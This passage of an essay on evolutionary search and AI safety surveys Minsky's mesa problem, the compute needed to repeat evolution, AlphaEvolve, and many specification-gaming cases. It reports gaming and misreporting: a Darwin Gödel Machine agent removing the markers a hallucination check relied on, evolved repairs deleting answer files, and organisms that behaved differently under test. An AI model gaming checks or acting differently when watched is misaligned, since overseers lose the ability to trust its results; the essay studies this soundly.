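Minsky's diagnosis starts from *hill-climbing*, which means making small changes and continuing in whichever direction raises the score. This works well if the score changes smoothly, but Minsky argued that in hard problems a small change usually makes either no difference or a very large one. He called this the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills of the American Southwest. A climber on a flat plain has no slope to follow and wanders without learning anything. Minsky thought that finding any significant peak at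 all was a greater difficulty than getting stuck on a minor one, which people often assume is the main danger.

Friedberg's method also credited the wrong instructions, because it kept a record of each one separately, and an instruction in the middle of a program is useful only in combination with others. According to Minsky, the project's one real success came when the experimenters broke a problem into parts and had the machine solve them in order.

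### When two changes have to come together

Simple arithmetic shows how much testing a mesa can require. Suppose a program has 1,000 instructions, each with 50 alternatives. There are then 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 ways to change one instruction. If exactly one of these is the improvement the program needs, a computer can find it in at most 50,000 tests.

Now suppose that the program needs two particular changes, and that neither helps without the other. There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs of places, and 50 × 50 = 2,500 ways to fill each pair. That makes 1,248,750,000 candidates, or about 1.25 billion. In general, the number of candidates for k simultaneous changes is

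C(1000, k) × 50ᵏ,

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k places out of 1,000. At a million tests per second, the time to try them all grows as follows.

| Changes needed at once | Candidates | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 | 1.25 billion | 21 minutes |
| 3 | 21 trillion | 8 months |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 8,200 years |

If each of two changes helps a little by itself, selection can keep one while the search continues for the other. This reduces the worst case from 1.25 billion tests to about 100,000. The weasel program was fast for the same reason.

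Real programs are usually more forgiving than this. Many different changes may do the same job, and a harmless change may survive in a large population until the other change it needs appears. But a million tests per second is optimistic. A checkers program has to finish several games before it gets a score, which takes far longer than a millionth of a second.

The checkers player largely avoided the mesas because it was a neural network. Slightly increasing a number in the network tends to change its evaluations slightly, so selection can improve it gradually. Muller's Chessiverse alters raw machine instructions, as Friedberg did, so it probably faces a much harder search.

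### Why people don't evolve software

*Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (Yampolskiy, 2018) concludes from surveys of the field and its best-known results that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch and without human assistance. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote the paper after posting a joke on 1 April 2016 that Google was laying off programmers because evolution would now write its software. A few journalists asked him for interviews, and he then looked for an existing explanation of why nobody works this way but found none.

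Yampolskiy's requirements are modest. He counts software as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it, and as made "from scratch" if the process does not start from an existing version of the program, although the program may use existing libraries. His most striking example is AI Programmer, a system that took 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi" followed by some stray characters. A program that printed "I love all humans" took about six million. Yampolskiy admits it may be unfair to single out an unreviewed preprint, but he considers it typical of the field.

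Yampolskiy considers several explanations, three of which seem strong. One is that the space of working programs is very large and discrete. Hill-climbing does well when nearby candidates have similar scores, but a single wrong instruction can ruin a program. Minsky made essentially the same diagnosis almost sixty years earlier, and experiments since then have supported it. Yampolskiy quotes a review which found that evolved programs contained at most two nested loops.

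Scoring is another obstacle. A chess program can be scored by its games, but something like an operating system is hard to score automatically. If people have to try every candidate themselves, each generation becomes extremely slow. This matters for premise 2 because much of what people do has no automatic score either.

The remaining explanation is a lack of computing power, which Yampolskiy supports largely with estimates of how much it would take to repeat biological evolution. He also observes that most improvements in the field came from running larger searches. John Koza, who established genetic programming, reported that a 28.8-day run on a thousand-node machine produced two patentable inventions. Yampolskiy classes such results as optimisation, not new software. That is fair on his definition, but a patentable invention that nobody designed is still good evidence for premise 1.

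Some of his other arguments are weaker. He quotes a theorem that limits the information in an evolved program to roughly what the evolutionary program already contained. The theorem is true, but a similar limit applies to AlphaZero, whose parameters follow from fairly short training code, the random numbers it used and a lot of computation. A short program can produce very capable output if it runs long enough. It also seems odd to criticize evolutionary computation because schoolchildren can't name the most complex digital organism.

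*Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* (2013) reaches a similar but milder conclusion. Evolutionary algorithms rival human designers at some tasks, such as controlling finless rockets and repairing software bugs, but their solutions tend to be limited in complexity. Both assessments cover only what people had achieved, so they don't show that more is impossible, but they make it hard to believe that blind variation on ordinary computer code will soon produce anything general.

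### What human evolution would cost to repeat

Blind variation did once produce general intelligence, through biological evolution. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that because evolution produced human intelligence, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

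Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of this reasoning. The *argument from problem difficulty* is that evolution's success shows intelligence is not too hard to find, so engineers will probably find it by some method of their own. The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* is that engineers will have enough computing power to evolve intelligence directly. Only the second can be checked by comparing the computing power needed with the computing power available, and Shulman and Bostrom attempted a rough comparison.

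They assumed that the relevant history is the billion years or so in which nervous systems evolved, because an engineer already has computers and can skip the evolution of molecules and cells. The largest share of the computation would go to running the brains whose behaviour selection tests. They estimated that 10¹⁹ insects are alive and assumed that each has 10⁵ neurons, like a fruit fly. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiplied by ten to include other animals. Simulating a neuron for one second takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations in a very simple model. Models of whole groups of neurons might need a hundred or a thousand times fewer operations per neuron, and highly detailed models might need 10¹⁰.

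To fit a billion years into one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than life. The required speed is therefore

neurons × operations per neuron per second × 10⁹.

The high estimate is 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom give a low estimate of 10³¹, but their own inputs seem to give 10³⁴, since the neuron that takes the least computation on their list needs about one operation per second. This thousandfold difference is a small part of the range.

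These figures are speeds, but people usually measure AI training in total operations. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so a year at these speeds comes to roughly 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Repeating evolution would take about 600 billion times as many operations at the low end, and about 6 × 10²⁴ times as many at the high end. Leading developers seldom publish their totals, so any figure for a 2026 model is uncertain. But even the low estimate is six billion times larger than a run with a hundred times as many operations as Grok 4's.

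Yampolskiy quotes a separate estimate of about 10⁵⁰ operations for human evolution, which counts DNA copying and protein production instead of neural activity. The two methods count such different things that their results could easily have differed by more, but neither is precise enough for the agreement to mean much.

An engineer would not have to copy evolution's inefficiencies. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and much of it went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. And because a big brain uses energy and takes time to mature, selection may work against intelligence even where it is useful. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could save many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they can't say whether it would save 5, 10 or 25. The savings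 would have to close a gap of about 12 to 25 orders of magnitude, so the project could be either feasible or hopeless.

They also leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which might be enormous if the simulation had to be realistic. But a well-chosen test might measure a creature's competence with far less computation than simulating its whole life. On balance, they doubt that computational savings alone can make the argument from evolutionary algorithms succeed. That seems right for blind variation, but the argument from problem difficulty remains, because it does not depend on repeating evolution.

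### The observation selection effect

Both arguments assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence. The fact that it happened on Earth, the only planet anyone has studied closely, does not show this, because nobody would be here to ask if it hadn't. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

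Shulman and Bostrom compare a world where most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with one where only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Every civilisation in either world will find that evolution produced its ancestors, so we don't seem able to tell which world we live in from that observation alone. If we live in the second, repeating evolution once would almost certainly fail, and the budget above would have to cover a vast number of planets.

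Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone wakes up, learns these rules and then finds that her room is among the first ten. She wants to know how the coin landed.

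Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), she reasons as if she were randomly selected from all the people who exist. Her observation was certain given heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance given tails. The probability of heads is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.01), or 100/101. Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), she also treats her existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before she sees her room number, this makes tails a hundred times more likely than heads. Her low room number then exactly cancels that advantage, so the probability of heads is one half.

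The choice between these assumptions greatly affects the evolutionary argument. SIA favours the world in which intelligence evolves easily by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that world has so many more observers like us. Almost no evidence about biology could outweigh this. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to such confidence based on almost no observation. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any chance at all to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Resting premise 2 on an assumption with such consequences would be unwise.

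Under SSA, our existence alone does not help tell the two worlds apart, but other facts can if observers were not bound to find them. For example, human intelligence did not require bats to evolve echolocation. If echolocation occurs either on 1 percent of suitable planets or on all of them, finding it on Earth makes the second possibility a hundred times more likely relative to the first.

### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

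The best evidence of this kind is *convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability independently. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows separated from the human line about 300 million years ago, and an untrained crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants are another example. No selection effect required any of these animals to become clever, so evolving a fairly sophisticated nervous system from a simple one can't be exceedingly hard.

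The evidence does not show how hard the earliest and latest steps toward human-level intelligence were. All of these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and neurons may have been very hard to evolve. An obscure feature of that ancestor could also have made later brains possible, much as animals with very different eyes share some of the proteins and genes that build them. Human-level intelligence is known to have evolved only once. That is weaker evidence of difficulty than it appears, since humans may have occupied the niche before any other species could. Crow brains might also work in a way that would not extend to human-level thought. Shulman's slides on the same subject list three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, it is a hard step from the level of crows and chimpanzees, or the ancestral brain was unusually easy to extend.

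The timing of intelligence on Earth also suggests how many unlikely steps it required. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson studied models in which intelligence requires several *hard steps*, each of which would normally take longer than the whole life of the planet. Among planets where all n steps happen within the habitable period T, the proportion where they have happened by time t is (t/T)ⁿ. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and has 1.1 billion left, then t/T is 0.8. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21 percent, of these planets would have completed them as early as Earth did. With fifty, only about 1 in 70,000 would have. Earth's history therefore fits a few hard steps much better than dozens.

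This does not show how hard each step was. Hanson gives the example of someone who has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error. If we hear only about successes, a lock that normally takes a hundred hours and one that normally takes a million years will seem to have taken about the same time, because both must have opened quickly by luck. Even so, under the model it is unlikely that more than one hard step has occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated.

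Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives the evolutionary argument mixed and perhaps moderate support. This seems reasonable, and it is more useful to an engineer than to a biologist because an engineer does not need to evolve neurons or wait for an oxygen atmosphere. The hard steps most likely to matter to an engineer are therefore in brain design, where the evidence from convergent evolution and timing is most reassuring. This evidence suggests that a search for intelligent designs could succeed without impossible luck, which makes a faster search method more valuable. Blind variation would still need too much computation to be practical.

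### How information changes the cost

Gradient descent is much faster than blind selection when it applies. In a network with a billion parameters, finding which way to move each one by changing them one at a time and remeasuring the error would take a billion tests for a single step. Backpropagation calculates all billion slopes together by working backwards through the network, using about as much computation as three tests. Evolution can change many parameters at once, so it does better than one test per parameter would suggest, but most of its random changes have very little to do with the direction of improvement. AlphaZero's large network could be trained from random numbers in hours partly because gradient descent calculates that direction instead of relying on guesses.

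Variation can also be less well informed than this without being completely blind. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* describes experiments in which mutations were more likely to produce patterns with short descriptions. Evolution reached simple targets sooner than it did when all patterns were treated alike, although in some cases the gain was slight. The problems were tiny, with targets no larger than 16-by-16 grids of binary digits, but the results show that a general preference for simplicity can help when the target is simple.

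Blind variation has also had at least one impressive success with real programs. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) evolved programs that learn from data, starting with a population of empty programs. The system changed them at random and periodically selected those that performed best on the given tasks. The first tasks used data labelled by "teacher" networks with random parameters. Blind search produced small neural networks trained by gradient descent, which is the standard form of informed search. In later tasks, programs had to distinguish two kinds of object in small photographs.

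The experimenters also started some runs from an existing algorithm and let it evolve. When a program was at risk of memorising its examples, evolution produced something like dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When a task required fast learning, evolution produced programs that reduced the size of their learning steps over time. Researchers had already invented both techniques, which makes it easier to recognise that these results were worthwhile.

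AutoML-Zero, which appeared two years after Yampolskiy's paper, is close to a counterexample to it. A small neural network with its training rule might take an experienced programmer about an hour to write. The people running the experiment chose the available mathematical operations and supplied a score that gave credit for partial success, which made the search possible without specifying the answer. AutoML-Zero is better evidence than the checkers player that blind variation can invent a method and not just tune one. But the methods it found were small, and its score was quick to calculate.

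### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, keeps selection but replaces random changes with suggestions from large language models, which are neural networks trained by gradient descent on enormous amounts of text, including code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model as the generator, which introduces variation, and the evaluator as the fitness function.

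1. A person writes a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt for the language model.
3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
5. Correct programs with high scores go into the database, and the next round can build on them.

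*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to code for calculating with encrypted data, describes how AlphaEvolve avoids filling its database with near-copies of one program. Some versions keep separate populations, called islands. Others group programs by traits such as length or complexity and save the best in each group. This matters because a program with a mediocre score may contain an idea that becomes useful later, such as one of two changes that only help together.

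The AlphaEvolve result that attracted the most attention is a method for multiplying two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The method taught in school uses 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses 49 when applied twice. DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than fifty open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of them and improved on it in about 20 percent.

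*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, lists practical uses of AlphaEvolve in data centre scheduling, circuit design and the code that multiplies matrices on AI chips. DeepMind reported that a better scheduling rule recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources on average, and that faster matrix code cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 percent. Outsiders can't easily check those figures, but anyone can check the multiplication method by working through it. The gain in training time is small, but it came from changes that Gemini models themselves proposed.

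Several groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 problems. With equal budgets, it also beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 6 of 9. Nine problems is a small sample, but the results suggest that the method does not depend on anything only Google has. *CVEvolve* (2026) applies the method to algorithms that process scientific data. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites EvoX, also from 2026, as an example of "meta-evolution". The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to a coding program that rewrites itself.

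In the earlier calculation, a blind process that needs three changes at once has to search 21 trillion candidates. Someone who understands the program may see that the changes belong together, for instance because renaming a variable in one place means renaming it everywhere. A language model trained on code can often see this too, so it can suggest in one step a combination of changes that random mutation would take months to find. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that each suggestion takes ten seconds and only one in a hundred contains the right three changes. The search then takes about 17 minutes on average, so a language model can be worth using even though its suggestions are slow and expensive.

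If only one change is needed, blind variation works much better, because it can try all 50,000 possibilities in a twentieth of a second. However the changes are generated, the results still have to be scored. AlphaEvolve, for example, works on problems where a computer can check a solution, which excludes much human work.

### Whether this is still low-intelligence selection

It is debatable whether AlphaEvolve supports an argument about processes that understand nothing of their task. One reason to think it does is that the evaluator keeps whatever scores well, whether or not the reasoning behind it was good. Many of the language model's suggestions fail, and nobody designs the winning program in detail. The model is itself a product of gradient descent, which understands nothing. On this view, AlphaEvolve is one unintelligent process built on another, and the language model's intelligence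 is the kind of thing that, according to premise 1, such processes can produce.

The case against calling this process mindless is that the intelligence came mostly from people. The model learned from code and explanations that human programmers had written, so its suggestions are much closer to an engineer's repairs than to Muller's random mutations. People also contribute more to each run than the list of steps shows. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts working with AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would lead it to valid solutions.

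The second answer is more convincing if the question is what blind selection can do. AlphaEvolve's results are not evidence that random mutation could achieve more, just as a breeder's success with horses doesn't show what would have happened without the breeder. Much the same is true of language models. Training them has produced far broader competence than any evolved program, with a tiny fraction of the computation that repeating evolution is estimated to need, but human writing gave that training an enormous head start.

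The safety argument doesn't depend on the process being blind, however, and informed variation can produce capable software with far less computation. Premise 2 is therefore implausible for evolution from random code on any foreseeable computer, but much more plausible for gradient descent on human writing. AlphaEvolve gives the premise less direct support, because each run produces a program for one task and the general competence is in the language model that writes the suggestions. An expert can also usually read its programs, which are ordinary code, but not the model's billions of parameters.

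## Evolved programs that passed the test in unintended ways

How much premise 3 matters in practice depends on whether selection produces programs that exploit gaps between a score and what its author wants. Scoring well in a way the author did not intend is called *specification gaming* or, often among machine-learning researchers, reward hacking. Neither name implies that the program is trying to cheat.

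Many of the best-known cases come from Lehman and colleagues, who asked researchers on the field's mailing lists for stories about their own experiments and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. The cases that bear on premise 3 have three main causes: the score measures the wrong thing, the environment contains a bug, or the test differs from the conditions in which people want to use the program. Some cases have more than one of these causes.

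### Creatures that fell instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Their bodies were made of connected blocks, and small neural networks controlled the forces at their joints. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like movements to push themselves along, and he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds.

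The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, and falling turns that energy into speed. Some creatures somersaulted, which carried them further. Sims corrected this by letting each creature settle before measuring its movement.

The simulator had worked properly, so the fault was in the score. Falling is also much easier to evolve than walking. A few mutations can make a body taller, but a useful leg needs a suitable shape and a network that moves it at the right times. Blind selection struggles when several changes have to occur together, so it will tend to reach the simpler solution first.

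A corrected score can also reward unintended behaviour. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted creatures that jumped, and at first he scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better, which would have looked like a great success from the numbers alone, but when he watched them, he saw that they were not jumping. Each had a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so that the foot swung high into the air.

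### Winning by crashing the opponent

Sims's swimming creatures illustrate a different cause. Speed through water is a reasonable measure of swimming, but his simulator calculated motion with a simple approximation whose errors could build up when things moved quickly. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, and the errors pushed them along at unrealistic speeds. Sims repaired the simulator, and the creatures later evolved more realistic ways of moving.

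An evolved program can also win by exploiting a bug in its opponent. In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin that ended with a five-in-a-row competition on an infinite board. Most students submitted ordinary search programs, but one entry was an evolved neural network. Its designer wanted a good player, and selection favoured networks that won games. The network took the board as input and produced the coordinates of its move, using an encoding that allowed extremely large numbers.

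The evolved player won many games by immediately choosing a very distant square. Its opponents enlarged their internal copies of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. Lehman and colleagues report no correction, although limiting how far away a player could move would have prevented these crashes. The wins were valid under the competition's rules, but they did not show that the network was good at five-in-a-row.

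The case matters for evolved chess players because Muller's Chessiverse also awards a point when an opponent forfeits. A program that reliably led its opponents into positions where they made illegal moves could score as well as one that captured kings. Reasoning models have since cheated at chess too, but more directly.

Evolved programs can also score well because of numerical errors. Robert Feldt evolved software to stop aircraft safely on a carrier by controlling the pressure on a braking cable, and he penalised programs for large forces on the aircraft and pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. These programs produced forces so large that the number exceeded what the computer could store and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded a perfectly gentle landing, although the same controller would have been disastrous on a real aircraft.

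### Program repairs that repaired nothing

The GenProg system evolves repairs for faulty programs. Its users want a working program, and its fitness function counts how many of their tests the program passes. This often works, but Lehman and colleagues describe three cases where it went wrong.

In the first case, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave GenProg a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the program's output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers in the wrong order. A test that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have caught this. The people who wrote the tests probably never thought to add one, because no human programmer would offer an empty list as a repair.

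Another experiment compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, although inspection showed that they were still broken. One program had deleted the text files. The scoring code treated the missing files as a perfect match, so that program and all its competitors got full marks. The intended measure was sensible here, but programs were able to alter the files it depended on.

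In the remaining case, to avoid endless calculations, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept for ever, and these never reached the limit because a sleeping program performs no calculations. The researchers had measured only processor time, but they also cared about elapsed time.

Better scoring and restrictions on what the programs could do eventually solved all of these problems, and GenProg then produced real repairs. But the researchers had to notice each problem first. They discovered the deleted files because several perfect scores appeared at once, and a less conspicuous fault might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

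### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during the test

Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, which are self-copying programs like those in Ray's artificial world. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster, so they copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, and faster copying would have complicated this, so he tried to remove every mutation that sped up copying.

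Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and destroyed the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. This should have prevented copying rates from rising. They stayed level at first but later rose.

Ofria found that he had been giving every organism the same inputs in the test environment. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test but still copied themselves quickly in the normal environment. He had unintentionally selected for this behaviour, because his system destroyed organisms only if they copied themselves quickly during the test.

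He first corrected for this by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution used in the normal environment. This helped, but organisms then evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could benefit from the task afterwards.

A simplified calculation shows why this can pay. Suppose an organism performs the task with probability p, passes the test only if it doesn't perform the task there, and later gains a benefit b each time it does. Its expected benefit is

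(1 − p) × p × b.

An organism that performs the task with probability p benefits most, on average, when p is one half. It gains nothing if it never performs the task, or if it always does, because the system then destroys it. Making the test inputs look like normal ones could not prevent this strategy from working, because an organism that acts at random doesn't need to tell the test environment from the normal one.

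Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors in the normal environment. In effect, he monitored the organisms in use. The case is especially relevant to safety because his test was meant to keep an unwanted trait out of the population. Organisms with the trait could pass without understanding that they were being tested, so passing was poor evidence that the trait was absent.

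### A circuit that depended on one chip

A test can also measure the right thing and still be too narrow. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a chip whose internal connections a computer could rewrite. He used a corner of the chip with 100 cells, whose settings took up 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other.

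Many people thought a circuit couldn't tell the two tones apart with the resources allowed. It had no clock to time the tones and no parts outside the chip. Each cell responded in less than 5 nanoseconds, but even the faster tone repeated only every 100,000 nanoseconds.

For every candidate, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage during each burst. The fitness was

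(1/10) × | k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts) |.

Thompson had already closed one loophole by choosing nearly equal values for the constants k₁ and k₂, so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. When he set both constants to 1, small measurement effects gave these useless circuits some credit, and evolution got stuck on them.

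Evolution took two to three weeks to produce about 5,000 generations with a population of 50. The final circuit appeared to do the task perfectly and needed only 32 cells. Some of these cells had no connected path to the output, but holding them at a constant value made the circuit work less well. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. He found that one of the unconnected cells mattered greatly and that others had only a small effect, so Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) exaggerates when it claims that disabling any one of them destroyed the circuit's ability.

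According to Lehman and colleagues, the circuit's unusual design exploited manufacturing quirks of that particular chip and worked only at the temperatures in the laboratory. According to Damn Interesting, it also did not work reliably on other chips of the same type. The natural correction is to score each candidate on several chips at several temperatures, so that a circuit that needs one particular chip scores lower.

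This was hardly a failure by Thompson's own standards, since he had deliberately let evolution use whatever the silicon could do. Lehman and colleagues class the case among those that exceeded the experimenter's expectations. The score correctly measured how well the circuit worked on one chip in one room, but an engineer who wanted to manufacture the design would need it to work on other chips and in other places.

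### The oscillator that was a radio

An oscillator is a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an attempt to evolve one from ten transistors, without the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the timing. The target frequency was 25,000 cycles per second.

Layzell first tried rewarding only the frequency and strength of an oscillation. This did not work, because a random network of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate at all, so selection had nothing to build on. He therefore also rewarded the strength of the output when it was only noise. For frequencies above 60 cycles per second, the fitness was

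a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − | f_target − f |),

where a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency, f_min / f_max, rewards a steady signal. The last factor is largest when the frequency matches the target. At or below 60 cycles per second, the fitness was just a.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They appeared to be amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. Tracks on the circuit board and an open switch of very high resistance together served as an aerial. These circuits could score well because the equipment sampled each output for only 2 milliseconds, and a radio signal could stay steady for that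 long.

All three causes were present in this case. The score gave credit for amplified noise, the room contained an unexpected source of signals, and the test was much shorter than any ordinary use of an oscillator. The credit for noise is the most instructive of these because evolution could not start without it, yet it also let circuits score points without doing the task.

Bird and Layzell were interested in how new senses evolve, so they valued the radio as a discovery and do not report correcting the score. A longer measurement would probably have excluded the radio. Other circuits in Layzell's experiments also depended on the laboratory. Some worked only while connected to an oscilloscope, which provided a path for current. Others stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

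### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. As in AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes the changes. The agents edit their own code, but the language model inside them stays fixed. Each round has four steps.

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
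2. The parent examines records of its own performance and proposes an improvement to itself.
3. It writes the improvement into its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system scores the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a set of faults in real software projects, compared with 20 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had gained better tools for editing files and had started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

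These gains seem mostly real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, although its evolution had never used that test. An agent that had only exploited a quirk of SWE-bench should not have improved so much on another test. Selecting programs by their score can therefore also produce much of what the person who chose the score wanted.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to evolve agents that didn't falsely claim to have run a tool. The language model sometimes did this, and even made up the tool's output. The researchers scored the agents with a check that relied on special markers in the records of real tool use. One agent reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications in its ancestry, but without solving the problem. It had removed the markers from its records, despite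 an instruction not to change them, so the check found nothing wrong.

Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the researchers noticed this because the archive recorded every change. The researchers had also hidden the checking code from the agents, because the agents defeated the check more often when they could see that code. Hiding it reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because the check still depended on records produced by the agents' own code. GenProg's deleted files had exposed the same weakness.

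*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine in which agents can also edit the procedure that modifies them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine itself, agents could not change how parents were chosen. Giving agents more to edit may help them improve faster, but the people running the system then have more to protect.

### How often it happens

Lehman and colleagues set out to collect surprises and then chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Their 32 anecdotes prove that these outcomes occur but give almost no indication of how often, because nobody counted the uneventful experiments. Many of the anecdotes also describe legitimate solutions or resemblances to biology, which do not support premise 3.

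There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers usually publish the final version of an experiment and leave out the faults they corrected along the way. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what people intended to select for and what they actually selected for. They base this on experience rather than measurement, and they suggest a survey to find out how common surprises are.

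*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) examined the scoring programs for five tasks and found that three of them accepted programs that skipped most of the task. Five tasks are far too few to establish a general rate, and a search won't necessarily find a loophole in its scorer. But in the worst run of a task about scheduling transactions, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, which shows how thoroughly selection can spread an exploit once one program has it.

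*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that such exploits were a frequent failure in experienced users' experiments with AlphaEvolve. One user found that AlphaEvolve had created a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant. The developers had added an AI critic that looked for common loopholes before an experiment began, but exploits still often appeared afterwards.

*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a program meant to spread work evenly among the specialised parts, called experts, of a language model. An evolved version achieved a good balance by giving zero weight to 97 percent of them. The paper also found that exploits became more frequent and harder to spot when the language model editing the programs could rewrite a whole file instead of making limited edits. Informed variation makes it easier to find good programs and, it seems, loopholes as well.

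People usually corrected these faults once they found them. For example, *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports that two evolved programs broke a rule about how much data they could keep in memory, because the scoring program didn't check it. The researchers added the check, repaired the programs and repeated the test. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second AI agent inspects every program that passes, so that a program that exploits the test can't become a parent of the next generation.

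Such corrections do not always work. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Evolution put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' model of the forces allowed. They corrected the model, but the next results broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Ofria needed several attempts even though he knew which trait he wanted to remove.

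This record supports premise 3 fairly well. Selection finds gaps between a score and what its author intended, in many kinds of task and with both blind and informed variation. Half of Layzell's runs still produced real oscillators, and GenProg often repaired programs, so the record doesn't show that most evolved programs are useless or deceptive. The successful corrections are only partly reassuring, because they depended on someone noticing a fault before it did any harm.

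### A loophole is not a goal

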